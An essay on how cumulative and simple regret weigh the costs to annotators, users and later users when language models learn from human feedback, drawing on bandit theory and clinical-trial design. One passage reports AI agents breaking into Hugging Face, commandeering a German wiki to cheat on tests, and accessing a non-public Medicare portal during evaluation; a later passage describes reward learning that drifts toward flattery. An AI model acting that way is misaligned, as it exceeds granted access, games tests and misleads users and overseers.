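# Whose costs count while an AI model learns from people, before deployment and during it

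## Learning before deployment and learning during it

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) divides the building of such a model into pre-training, which gives it language and general knowledge from a very large body of text, and post-training, which fits its behavior to what people want. Much of post-training relies on people reading what the model writes and indicating what they prefer. The model can also keep learning from people during deployment, when it serves real users.

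To collect judgments, a developer has to show people responses, and some will be worse than the best the model could have produced. The people who receive these worse responses may be annotators, who are paid to judge or compare responses so that the model can learn from their judgments, or users who came with questions of their own. Later users, who use the model after learning ends, benefit from what it learned. One way to measure the losses is to count only the shortfall of the final model. Another is to count the shortfall of every response along the way. A third approach limits how much anyone may lose during learning, however large the eventual gain.

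### The comparison loop

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the basic loop in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*. The system receives a prompt, such as a request to explain compound interest to a child, and produces two responses. A person reads both and picks one. The system stores the prompt with the winner and the loser, and the model is updated to make responses like the winner more likely. Some developers collect all their comparisons from a fixed model before updating it, while others update the model continually as choices come in.

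Developers can update the language model in two ways. They can first fit a reward model, a second program that scores each response, so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. Or they can train the language model directly on the stored pairs. Either way, the person only picks the better of two responses, without rating how good either one is.

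To infer numerical values from people's choices, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every response a hidden value r. The chance of picking the first response is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(first) − r(second))), which depends only on the difference in value. If two responses are worth 0.8 and 0.4, a person picks the better one about 60% of the time. If they are worth the same, the person is equally likely to pick either. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence, and a model needs many of them, which is why Liu and colleagues treat the supply of human feedback as the bottleneck.

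### The bandit problem and the dueling bandit

Mathematically, this is a bandit problem, a repeated choice in which one learns how good an option is only by trying it. The name comes from slot machines, which are called "one-armed bandits" in American slang. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the standard example, a player facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each coin reveals something only about the machine it goes into. A player who stays with the machine that has paid best so far may never find a better one, but trying the others means putting coins into bad machines. Exploration means trying an option to learn about it although another looks better now, and exploitation means using the option that looks best.

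William Thompson, who first studied the problem in 1933, was thinking of clinical trials rather than casinos. In his version, a doctor must choose which of several treatments for a disease to give the next patient, who takes the place of the gambler's coin.

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options each round and sees only which one won. The comparison loop fits this form, with possible responses as the options. But the prompt changes from round to round, and a good explanation of compound interest is useless to someone who asked for a cake recipe. The system therefore has to learn a rule for choosing a response to each prompt, rather than find a single winning option. Researchers call the prompt the context and the problem a contextual dueling bandit.

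Liu and colleagues measure the loss in one round by its regret:

R = r(best) − (r(first) + r(second)) / 2

Here r(best) is the value of the best response to that prompt. Suppose it is 0.9. If the system shows responses with values 0.8 and 0.4, their average is 0.6 and the regret for that round is 0.3. If both responses have a value of 0.85, the regret is 0.05. The regret is zero only when both responses are as good as the best.

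The formula's scale is a convention. Liu and colleagues first write regret as the chance that a person would prefer the best response to the first response, plus the chance that they would prefer it to the second, minus one. On that version, the same two rounds have regrets of about 0.15 and 0.025, half as large as before. The choice of scale changes the amounts but not which round has the larger regret, so a regret of 0.3 is not yet a quantity of money, time or harm.

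The choice to average the two responses also matters. A user who reads both, recognizes the better one and keeps it ends up with 0.8, which is 0.1 short of the best, yet the formula counts a loss of 0.3. That figure is fair if the bad response wastes the user's time or misleads them, but otherwise it overstates the user's loss.

A round in which the person loses little may also teach the system very little. If the system already rates both responses at about 0.85, the person's choice between them adds almost nothing. The response worth 0.4 may have taught it more, if it was of a kind that the system had never tried.

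### Cumulative and simple regret

*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) splits the learner's job into choosing what to try in each round and recommending one option when the rounds are over. Cumulative regret is the sum of the shortfalls of everything the learner tried, while simple regret is the shortfall of the final recommendation alone. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) points out that a poor choice at any step before the last adds nothing to simple regret.

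An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Two systems learn from the same prompt, which arrives five times, and the best response is worth 0.9 each time.

| Round | Bold system shows | Regret | Cautious system shows | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.85 and 0.75 | 0.10 |
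| 4 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Cumulative regret | | 1.40 | | 0.40 |
| Final response | 0.9 | | 0.85 | |
| Simple regret | | 0 | | 0.05 |

The cautious system never came across the response worth 0.9, so it could not settle on it. Its cumulative regret was lower by 1.00, but the bold system's simple regret was lower by 0.05. If each system keeps giving its final response, the bold one makes up its deficit after twenty more requests. This calculation assumes, but does not establish, that a loss to a later user counts as much as a loss to an earlier one.

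Researchers call learning "pure exploration" when only the final choice counts, so poor payoffs in earlier rounds don't count against the learner. Pure exploration does not mean trying options at random. Bubeck and colleagues note that efficient exploration has to take past payoffs into account, because rounds are limited and some options need more of them than others.

With many different prompts, simple regret becomes an average. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li, 2026) averages it over the contexts that the system will meet in deployment, and allows a poor choice in some rare contexts as long as the average is good. If 1% of prompts get responses that fall short by 0.5, that adds 0.005 to the simple regret, a tenth of the cautious system's regret above. A final model can therefore look nearly perfect on this measure while serving people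 with unusual requests badly, so counting only the final model already involves deciding which later users matter and how much.

### Online users and paid annotators

Liu and colleagues match the two kinds of regret to two situations. In the first, a company runs a chatbot and keeps adjusting it to its users' preferences. The quality of every response matters, so the aim is to keep cumulative regret low. Their example is ChatGPT, which sometimes asks a user to choose between two responses while maintaining the quality of both. In the second, a developer pays annotators and wants a good final model from as few labels as possible. The quality of the compared responses doesn't matter as long as the comparisons are informative, so Liu and colleagues call low-quality but exploratory responses "safe to try" in this setting. Their algorithm picks the second response of each pair for its likely quality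 when learning from users, and for the information it would provide when learning from annotators.

The difference has a good reason. A user who asks about chest pain may have it and need a good response. An annotator who compares two responses to that question usually doesn't have chest pain, so a bad response doesn't deprive them of anything they need.

Users bring their own prompts, but a developer can also choose the prompts that annotators see. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) uses this control to choose both prompts and responses in the learning phase, in order to improve performance afterwards. Cumulative regret is a poor objective for a learner with this freedom. Brunskill and colleagues imagine a learner that can choose its own contexts and has to keep its cumulative regret low. It could pick one context, learn the right action for it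 and repeat that context forever, which would keep its regret low but teach it nothing about other contexts.

"Safe", though, refers to the value of the response to the person reading it, and that is only one of the costs.

### Who can bear a cost

Users served during learning are worse off when the system shows them a worse response than it could have. They also spend time on a second response they may not have wanted. Annotators do not depend on the responses, but they spend their working hours on them and have to read whatever exploration produces, including material nobody would choose to read. Developers pay for annotation, and when they learn from live users they risk annoying them; Brunskill and colleagues mention social media companies that knowingly give up some engagement for the length of an experiment. Any flaws that remain in the final model affect later users for as long as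 it stays in service. Outsiders who never use the model can still suffer from what it does.

Regret covers only part of this. Cumulative regret reflects the quality of the responses people received during learning, and simple regret reflects the quality of those later users will receive. Neither includes annotators' distress, and the developer's spending enters only indirectly, through the number of rounds. Outsiders are left out of r itself, which stands for how good a response is in the eyes of the person comparing. A persuasive letter that helps its author cheat a neighbor may have a high r. The neighbor's loss counts only if the person judging marks the letter down for it.

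### When learning happens and which losses count

Liu and colleagues pair learning before deployment with simple regret and learning during deployment with cumulative regret. When a model learns and how its learning is scored are separate distinctions, though the pairing is natural enough that readers can easily take them for one.

In an A/B test, a company shows version A of a page or a model to some of its users and version B to others to find out which does better. The test happens entirely during deployment, yet *On the Complexity of A/B Testing* (2014) treats it purely as a search for the better version and explicitly sets aside possible long-term effects on the users. In *Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification*, Degenne, Nedelec and colleagues (2018) point out that the test also has a cost, its cumulative regret, and they construct a family of methods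 that lets a company give more weight to low regret or to a quick decision. In an invented example, 1,000 users are split evenly between versions worth 0.9 and 0.8. The 500 who get the worse version lose 0.1 each, for a cumulative regret of 50. If the company then picks the better version, the same test has a simple regret of zero.

Two trials can both take place before a product reaches the general public and differ in whether regret during the trial matters. Bubeck and colleagues say that cumulative regret is the relevant measure in a trial for a severe disease, because the people in the test need the cure. For a cosmetic cream, they call the regret of the test phase "irrelevant", because the company tests its formulas first and sells the best one later.

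Brunskill and colleagues, meanwhile, use clinical trials as an example of pure exploration. They argue that doctors can watch trial patients closely for adverse effects, which they could not do for everyone who takes the drug afterwards, and that a measured risk in a short trial can be worth taking. Their paper therefore uses trial patients to show why only the final policy counts, while the other paper uses them to show why every outcome does. The two papers differ over how sick the patients are and how well someone is looking after them, not over the mathematics. Whether the learning happens before or during deployment has little to do with the disagreement.

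| | Only the final choice counts | Every outcome counts |
|---|---|---|
| Learning before general release | Annotators compare responses; volunteers test a cream | Patients in a trial for a severe disease |
| Learning during deployment | An A/B test that only has to find the better version | A chatbot asks its users to compare responses |

Learning before release can also hurt people who take no part in it. This was hard to imagine when models in training only wrote text for annotators. But an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line, can reach other people's computers while its developer is still training or testing it. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the main driver was a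 research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the company found evidence that training may have reinforced some of the behavior behind the intrusion. In September, Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it as a base for cheating on tests.

In a third case, the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a health statistics site (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) gives OpenAI's account that this happened during an internal evaluation, and adds that neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence of access to patient records. An evaluation is not strictly training, so this case shows harm before release more clearly than harm from learning. The Hugging Face case comes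 closer to showing harm from learning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was drafting a framework for disclosing incidents that surface in training, evaluation or deployment, so the company no longer treats release as the point where reportable harm begins.

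## The case for counting only the final model

A developer may train a model on a few thousand comparisons and then serve it millions of times. A flaw that survives training can affect users every time they use the model, whereas a bad response during training reaches one annotator once. So anyone who wants to keep the total loss low has a reason to accept bad responses in training if they make the final model better.

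The other reason is that the people reading those responses are annotators, who agree to the work, are paid for it, and don't need the responses for anything themselves. On this view, the regret of a training round doesn't measure a loss to anybody. Shielding annotators from bad responses might not even help them, because the system would learn less from each comparison and need them to read more.

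Either of the two reasons can fail while the other holds. According to the argument from numbers, people lose something by taking part in a model's learning, but later users gain more. This argument fails if there are few later users. The argument from paid consent doesn't depend on the number of later users, but it fails if the work does real harm or if the annotators had little choice about taking it.

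### Selection by uncertainty

A developer who cares only about the final model can choose responses for the information they will provide. Liu and colleagues do this with a set of reward models, each trained separately on the comparisons collected so far. The models' scores tend to be similar for kinds of response that are common in the data and to differ for the rest. To pick the first of two responses for an annotator to compare, the system draws one reward model at random and takes the response that model scores highest. This approximates Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. To pick the second, the system uses every reward model to predict how likely the first response is to beat each candidate, then takes the candidate on which the predictions differ most.

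Suppose three reward models give the first response a 50%, 51% and 52% chance of beating candidate A, and a 20%, 55% and 90% chance of beating candidate B. The system shows the annotator B, because a comparison with A would hardly change the models. Whichever response the annotator prefers, the choice is evidence against at least one of the models, and the next update brings their predictions closer together.

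The rule selects B without regard to its quality, and B will often be bad. A partly trained model already writes the kinds of response that people have preferred. The kinds it has learned little about are mostly departures from those, and most departures probably make a response worse. But if all the reward models predicted that a candidate would lose badly, they would agree about it and the system would pass it over, so annotators repeatedly see responses that could turn out either good or bad.

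Liu and colleagues compared three rules in a simulation, with a separate reward model standing in for the human judge. The rule meant for live users, which picks two responses that both look good, gave the best responses during learning, and a rule that picked the most uncertain pair gave the worst. The mixed rule described above, which pairs a promising response with an uncertain one, produced the best final model, followed by the most-uncertain rule and then the rule for live users. So the best rule for later users still showed the annotator one promising response each time. The simulation measured how good the responses were, but did not measure what reading them would be like for a person.

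A learner can also use its uncertainty to choose which people to learn from. The method of Brunskill and colleagues favors patients or users whose results would most reduce the learner's uncertainty about the population it will later serve. They prove that if people arrive at random, a standard measure of that uncertainty cannot on average fall below d/T, where d is the number of features in the model and T the number of rounds, whichever treatments the learner picks. Choosing the people as well can remove the factor d in the best case. In tests on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and on joke recommendations, their method needed fewer samples than competing methods. It also places the burden of learning on certain people, such as patients with a rare disease or an unusual genetic marker, because they are informative.

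### Probe options

A simpler reason good options can be uninformative is that they nearly always succeed. In *Learning What to Recommend*, Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2026) study the logistic bandit, where each trial ends in success or failure and the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve with an option's hidden score. The curve is almost flat near the top, so an option that succeeds 98% of the time is hard to tell from one with a slightly lower score. If the chance of success is p, one trial carries p(1 − p) units of information about the score, which is about 0.018 at 98% and 0.23 at 63%, thirteen times as much.

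In their experiment, the learner had 128 ordinary options, each a combination of seven two-way settings. The worst combination succeeded about 88% of the time and the best about 98%. A second version added 14 probe options, which nobody would deploy because they succeeded only about 63% or 37% of the time. With the probes available, the two pure-exploration methods usually needed only a few hundred rounds to bring simple regret below 0.01, a standard that allows roughly one wrong setting out of seven. Without the probes, they needed several thousand. The usual form of Thompson sampling, which is designed for low cumulative regret, also improved, but less reliably, because it does not specifically target the probes.

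The probes reduce the number of rounds, but not necessarily the total loss. Suppose one design spends 300 rounds on probes and another spreads 4,000 rounds evenly over the ordinary options. A probe falls short of the best option by 0.48 on average, which adds up to about 145. An ordinary option falls short by about 0.03, which adds up to about 130. If the developer pays a fixed wage per round and the annotator loses nothing, the probes are more than ten times cheaper. If each round involves a different person who needed a success, the total loss is about the same, but with probes it falls on 300 people instead of 4,000.

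The benefit also depends on having informative bad options to try. Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues prove that when every option lies on the flat part of the curve, no method can guarantee a simple regret below the order of d/√(κT), where κ is one divided by the curve's slope at the best option. Halving the regret then takes about four times as many rounds. Methods designed for low cumulative regret already match that rate on average, so permission to show bad options helps little in this case.

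The result applies most directly to feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. When people compare two responses, the curve is flat where one response is almost sure to win, so comparing two excellent responses can still be informative if they are closely matched.

### The break-even point

Whether faster learning is worth the losses it causes depends on how often people will use the result. Suppose two methods each show 1,000 responses during learning. Method X tries riskier responses and loses 0.20 per response during learning, but only 0.001 per later use. Method Y tries safer ones and loses 0.02 per response during learning, then 0.010 per later use.

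| Later uses | Total loss, method X | Total loss, method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 201 | 30 |
| 20,000 | 220 | 220 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 10,020 |

X starts 180 behind and gains 0.009 at each later use, so it catches up after 180 / 0.009 = 20,000 uses and does less total harm after that. A popular chatbot would pass 20,000 responses quickly, but a model built for a single clinic might never reach that number.

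With a million later uses, X is still better even if a loss during learning counts forty times as much as a loss afterwards, since the break-even point is 800,000 uses. This is the strongest form of the argument from numbers, because it is compatible with the people involved in learning losing something.

This argument's weakness is that it depends on a small difference between the final models. If Y's final loss were 0.002 instead of 0.010, X would gain only 0.001 per use and would need 180,000 uses to catch up. If the final models were equally good, X would never catch up. To choose a method, the developer has to estimate this difference before either model exists. The example also gives both methods the same 1,000 responses, although a careful learner might close part of the gap by learning for longer. How much it can close is limited, because Bubeck and colleagues prove that a guarantee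 of low cumulative regret sets a lower bound on simple regret.

### The patient horizon

Medical statisticians have made this kind of calculation since the 1960s. They call all the patients who stand to benefit from a trial's conclusions, whether or not they are in the trial, the patient horizon. In *Sequential Medical Trials Involving Paired Data*, Chernoff and Petkau (1979) analyze a trial design based on this horizon that Anscombe proposed in 1963. N patients need one of two treatments. Doctors treat n pairs of patients, giving each treatment to one member of the pair, and then give the treatment that seems better to the remaining N − 2n. If the treatments differ by μ, the patients in the trial lose n × |μ| in total, because one in each pair gets the worse treatment. If the doctors then choose the wrong treatment, the remaining patients lose (N − 2n) × |μ|.

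Under Anscombe's rule, doctors who start with no information about the treatments should end the trial once the p-value falls to the number of pairs treated so far divided by the horizon. The p-value here is the chance that two equally good treatments would produce a lead at least this large in the same direction. After 100 pairs, the doctors would need a p-value of 0.005 if the horizon is 20,000 patients. If the horizon is 1,000, a p-value of 0.1 is enough, because waiting for stronger evidence would use up too many of the patients who could benefit from it.

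Chernoff and Petkau also give the best size for a trial when doctors must fix it in advance, and their answer agrees with a result Colton published in 1963. If the doctors' prior variance for μ equals the variance of outcomes between pairs, the best number of pairs is N / (√(9 + 4N) + 3).

| Patient horizon | Best number of pairs | Share of patients in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 49 | 1% |
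| 1,000,000 | 499 | 0.1% |

The best size for a trial grows roughly with the square root of the total number of patients, including those treated after the trial. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016) prove in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* that this holds for a wide range of outcomes and ways of valuing them. In one of their examples, doctors test a new treatment against a standard one known to work half the time. With 100 patients in all, only nine should get the new treatment before doctors choose for the rest.

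With a common disease, almost everyone who benefits is outside the trial. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, contrast coronary artery disease, which is common, with a rare childhood cancer, where a large part of the patient population may be in the trial. *N-of-1 Trials in Pediatric Oncology* considers the extreme case, a trial that splits every patient there will ever be between an effective and an ineffective treatment. Half of them get the ineffective one, so the patients as a group do no better than if their doctors had guessed, and no patients are left to benefit from the answer.

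A general chatbot is like the common disease, and a model for a small group of specialists is closer to the rare one. But the losses in a trial matter even when the horizon is very large. On the assumptions behind the table, the 998 people in the best trial for a million patients bear about half of the total expected loss. A larger horizon justifies a larger trial, so losses grow both inside and outside the trial. If the calculation left out the trial patients' losses, the best trial would enroll everybody, since a wrong final choice harms no one when no patients remain. With annotators, the labeling budget usually ends the learning before it reaches that extreme, so the stopping point reflects the developer's spending and not the annotators' losses.

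The horizon is also hard to know. Robertson and colleagues write that its exact value is never known, although its order of magnitude matters a great deal, and that trial designers almost never consider how common a disease is. Upton and Lee (1976) compared two ways of allocating treatments in *Importance of Patient Horizon in Sequential-Analysis of Binomial Clinical-Trials* and found that the choice between them mattered much less than getting the horizon wrong. Stallard and colleagues allow for a horizon that ends unpredictably, when a better treatment arrives. The same uncertainty applies to AI models, because their later uses stop when a newer model replaces them.

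### When the losses of testers drop out

Bubeck and colleagues count the regret from the test phase for a severe disease but not for a cosmetic cream, because "the test and cure phases coincide" only in the medical trial. A wrong treatment there counts as a large negative reward, while the cosmetic company only measures something like skin moisturization during its test.

But a severe disease will have new patients after the trial, just as the cream will have buyers after the test. The cosmetic example assumes that the people in the test have nothing to lose. A cream that gives volunteers a rash harms them whether or not it is sold, and a moisturization score may not reflect the rash.

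The assumption was easier to defend in its original setting. Work on programs that play the board game Go led Bubeck and colleagues to study simple regret. Simulating a bad move takes as much computing time as simulating a good one, and it hurts nobody. They recommend the measure for problems where trials use up resources rather than reduce rewards. Whether annotation is such a problem depends on how the work affects annotators, which can't be determined mathematically.

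Work on medicine sometimes makes the same assumption with less justification. Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues list clinical dose finding among the settings where rewards during exploration are "secondary", although patients in a dose-finding trial take the doses being tested. *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (2015) chooses a trial's size so that the final treatment rule has a regret of at most ε. It treats the population as a continuum, so the patients in any real trial make up a zero share of it. This approximation is convenient for common diseases but poor for rare ones.

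### Pricing or capping the losses

Someone who favors counting only the final model can accept this objection without giving up much. The developer can still use simple regret to compare learning methods, and account for testers' losses separately by putting a price on them or capping them.

Statisticians already have methods for valuing what happens to patients during a trial. Stallard and colleagues value the outcomes of trial patients and later patients with two separate functions, and the one for trial patients can include harms that later patients would not face. In their large-population formula, quadrupling each trial patient's expected loss halves the best trial size. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* applies a similar approach to a trial in haemophilia A, a rare bleeding disorder, weighing health gains against financial costs and potential harm during and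 after the trial.

To do the same for annotators, a developer would have to record what each of them read, record their distress separately, estimate how many later uses the model will have, and find a common unit for an annotator's bad afternoon and a user's bad response. Somebody would also have to decide how much harm to annotators counts. The haemophilia paper assumes a decision maker who represents society, whereas a developer that makes this decision itself gains by giving the harm little weight.

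A cap, which needs less arithmetic, could limit how many disturbing responses an annotator reads in a day or keep some kinds of response away from annotators entirely. But the developer must recognize a bad response before anyone reads it to hold it back, and selection by uncertainty favors the responses whose quality the reward models are least able to predict. A separate filter would catch only the kinds of harm its makers foresaw. If it also blocked the most informative responses, the developer would have to pay for more rounds of comparison or accept a worse final model.

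## The case for counting every response

Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together needs a good response today. If the system gives them a weaker one in order to learn from their reaction, they are worse off, and better responses for next month's users do not compensate them. On this view, users, unlike paid annotators, have a claim to the best response available now, even while the system is learning.

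"The best response available" could mean the response that is truly best or the one that looks best on the evidence so far. Regret compares each response with the truly best one, but nobody can owe a user that response, because the system may never have produced it. A developer can owe users the response that looks best so far, but any exploration would break that promise, because exploring means showing a response that looks worse. Bandit research uses a weaker standard, under which the system may explore but each user's shortfall counts in full, with the same weight as a later user's.

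### Patients and coins

In a 1933 paper, Thompson took into account the patients treated while doctors were still learning which treatment was better. A conventional trial fixes its size in advance, assigns the treatments in equal numbers and analyzes the results once, at the end. In *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026) object that this design puts controlling statistical errors ahead of the people enrolled. Patients go on receiving a treatment even when early results show that it is clearly inferior. Thompson proposed instead to give each treatment in proportion to the probability, based on the evidence so far, that it was the better one. Adaptive trials later took up this approach.

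Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, reduced the problem to two coins of unknown bias. A player gets a dollar for each head and wants the largest expected total. Robbins stresses that there is "no terminal decision to make". The player never has to say which coin was better, so only the choice of coin for each toss matters. Robbins scores a rule for choosing by how much the player loses per toss through not knowing the better coin. Picking a coin at random and sticking with it can lose 50 cents a toss, while keeping a coin after a head and switching after a tail loses at most about 17 cents a toss in the long run.

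Robbins also found a rule whose average loss approaches zero. The player tosses whichever coin has the better average so far, except on a few tosses scheduled in advance for each coin. The schedule never ends, but its tosses get rarer. Coin A might get tosses 1, 10, 100 and so on, and coin B tosses 2, 20, 200 and so on, which makes 13 scheduled tosses in the first million.

The average loss per person from exploration can therefore be close to zero, provided enough people come. It can be higher early on. If coin B is the better one but lands tails on toss 2, the player may not try it again until toss 20, and another tails then could delay the next try until toss 200.

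### Learning that does not end

Robbins's description fits a chatbot that keeps learning in deployment. If the developer never stops updating the model, there is no final model to evaluate by simple regret.

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* that developers should have models learn from deployment. Annotation and simulation cover only what somebody thought to include. Widening that coverage takes more annotation or more faithful simulations, which are increasingly expensive and still can't match the variety of real use. A deployed model encounters that variety, but under current practice it learns nothing from it.

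In this method, the model works on a task on the user's side and gets text back, such as an error message. The developer collects records of these attempts and has the model write general lessons from them. The developer then trains the model to respond without the lessons as it would with them. The updated model goes back to users, and the cycle repeats without annotators or numerical scores.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a model using users' follow-up messages. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The developer gives the model the original question again, this time with the complaint, and measures whether each word of the original response became more or less likely. Training reinforces the words that became more likely and discourages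 those that became less likely.

Annotators are poorly placed to supply this kind of information. They can judge which of two programs looks better, but the user who needed the program runs it and finds out whether it works. Users also ask about software, laws and local circumstances that changed after the annotators finished their work.

The evidence for this argument is limited. Dong and colleagues tested their method on two text games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, whose rules the model had to discover by playing. The model improved from round to round, but the games are simulations, so losing one hurts nobody. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 real conversations, but people had held those conversations with older models. Training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's responses to a rival's.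 The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on that test but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard math and coding prompts, so some users could be worse off after such an update.

Neither paper compares its method with spending the same effort on annotators. Both show that real use contains information a model can learn from. The claim that annotation could never supply that information is plausible but untested. Deployment also misses some information, because a user who gives up on a bad response, or believes it, often leaves nothing to learn from. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in the collection that Kleine Buening and colleagues used had no second message from the user, so they were no help in training.

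Even if the argument is right and developers must learn from users, it doesn't follow that those users' losses count. A developer could accept the argument and still judge the whole process by the model it will have next year. Only the claim that the person being served has on the developer rules that out.

### Thompson sampling, step by step

Neither of these methods deliberately tries a response that looks worse. A developer who wants to try such responses while counting every user's loss needs a rule for how often to do it, and Thompson sampling is the oldest such rule. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) recounts that researchers largely ignored it for decades, although several rediscovered it independently. Companies including Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn have since used it.

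Suppose a system can give either of two responses to a common question, and each use ends in success or failure. The first response has succeeded in 3 of 4 trials and the second in 1 of 2. The system started by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). After s successes and f failures, the plausibility of a rate p is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ, and the average rate, weighted by plausibility, is (s + 1) / (s + f + 2). That gives 4/6, or 67%, for the first response and 2/4, or 50%, for the second.

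Thompson sampling draws one plausible rate at random for each response and shows the response with the higher draw. If the draws are 0.61 for the first and 0.70 for the second, the user gets the second, even though a system that always picked the higher average would show the first. Thompson sampling then records the result, updates the curve for the response it showed, and draws again for the next user.

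The second response wins the draw exactly as often as it is likely to be the better one. Its curve is 6p(1 − p), and the chance that the first response's rate lies below p is 5p⁴ − 4p⁵. Multiplying the two and adding up over all values of p gives

∫ 6p(1 − p)(5p⁴ − 4p⁵) dp = 2/7

so about 29% of users get the second response. Each of them has an estimated 50% chance of success instead of 67%. Spread over everybody, that costs about five percentage points.

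The share changes with every result. With the first response's record fixed at 3 in 4, the share depends on the second response's record as follows.

| Record of the second response | Estimated success rate | How often the system shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Never tried | 50% | 33% |
| 1 success in 2 trials | 50% | 29% |
| 2 successes in 3 trials | 60% | 40% |
| 1 success in 3 trials | 40% | 17% |

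In an example from Russo and colleagues, one option has succeeded 600 times in 1,000, another 400 times in 1,000, and a third twice in 5. Thompson sampling picks the first about 82% of the time, the third about 18%, and the second practically never. The second and third have similar averages, but a thousand trials are enough to show that the second is worse than the first, while five trials show very little about the third. A cruder rule that reserves a fixed share of rounds for random choices would try the second and third equally often, and every user who got the second would get a worse option without adding any useful information.

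### Two responses for one user

When a chatbot asks a user to compare two responses, the version of Liu and colleagues' algorithm meant for live users chooses both by Thompson sampling. It picks the first response as it does for annotators, then picks the second the same way, drawing another reward model at random until the two responses differ. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) calls this double Thompson sampling and describes its aim as picking two responses that each have some chance of being the best.

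If we added to the earlier example a third response that had succeeded once in 10 trials, it would have about a 0.4% chance of being the best of the three. Drawing pairs in this way would put it in fewer than 2% of them, so almost every user would compare the two responses with a real chance of being the best. The second response would go from 29% of single responses to nearly every pair, but it would almost always appear beside the other strong candidate.

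So while the system's estimates of which response is best are still uncertain, they give no good reason to expect either response in the pair to be poor. Once the estimates are nearly certain, almost every draw picks the same response, and the rule that the two must differ means that the pair has to include a worse one. In the procedure of Dwaracherla and colleagues, the system stops drawing after a set number of identical draws and picks the second response at random from its candidates, of which there were 100 in their experiments. That did no harm there, because a program stood in for the human raters. With live users, the system could show a single response whenever the draws keep picking the same one, and it would lose only a comparison whose result it could already predict.

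### One disaster in a low total

Cumulative regret is a sum, so it doesn't show how the losses are spread across people. A system that gives 10,000 people responses that are each 0.01 short of the best has a cumulative regret of 100. A system that gives 9,999 people the best response and one person advice that falls short by 50 has a cumulative regret of 50, even if that person ends up in hospital.

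The usual measures also understate how bad the worst responses are. If each use counts as a success or a failure, a dull response and a dangerous one both count as one failure. When Liu and colleagues write regret in terms of the chance that a person would prefer the best response, a terrible response shown beside the best adds at most 0.5. Their other formula uses the hidden values directly and has no such limit, but it is hard to infer from people's choices how bad the worst responses are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response 5 points below the best loses to it 99.3% of the time, and one 10 points below loses 99.995% of the time. To tell them apart, the developer would have to show each to hundreds of people.

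Defenders can reply that doctors could judge how much worse a dangerous dose is than a dull explanation, and the developer could weight the loss to match instead of learning severity from users' choices. This helps, but small gains can still outweigh rare disasters in an expected total. A one-in-a-million chance of a loss of 10,000 adds only 0.01 to the expected loss, and a slightly clumsy sentence might add as much.

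A better reply is that the position started from each person's claim to a good response. Someone who was told to take a dangerous dose still has a complaint, even if other people got good responses. Anyone who takes this seriously needs something like a safety constraint in addition to the sum.

In the table above, Thompson sampling shows the untried response to a third of users, more often than the one with a mediocre record, because it starts with a uniform prior. Sokolova and colleagues note that this prior makes a success rate of 95% as likely in advance as one of 50%, which is far too hopeful for most untested treatments and probably for most unusual responses. If the system starts with a prior proportional to (1 − p)³, whose average is 20%, it shows the untried response to about 4% of users instead of 33%. A cautious prior protects the people served early, but it also delays the discovery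 of good unusual responses.

### Approval and benefit

Regret is also only as accurate as the reward signal used to calculate it. Suppose users approve of a flattering response 90% of the time and of an honest correction 70% of the time, although the correction does them more good. Thompson sampling will learn to flatter, and its recorded regret per response will fall toward zero while users do worse than they would with the correction. Having more users will only make this happen sooner.

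Learning from conversations doesn't remove the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method can be read as maximizing the user's own hidden reward, but only "under idealized assumptions" about how people reply and how the model uses the reply. The complaint about a yes-or-no question is an easy case, because the user could see that they hadn't got what they asked for. A user who receives a confident but wrong account of their tax position may well miss the error and thank the model.

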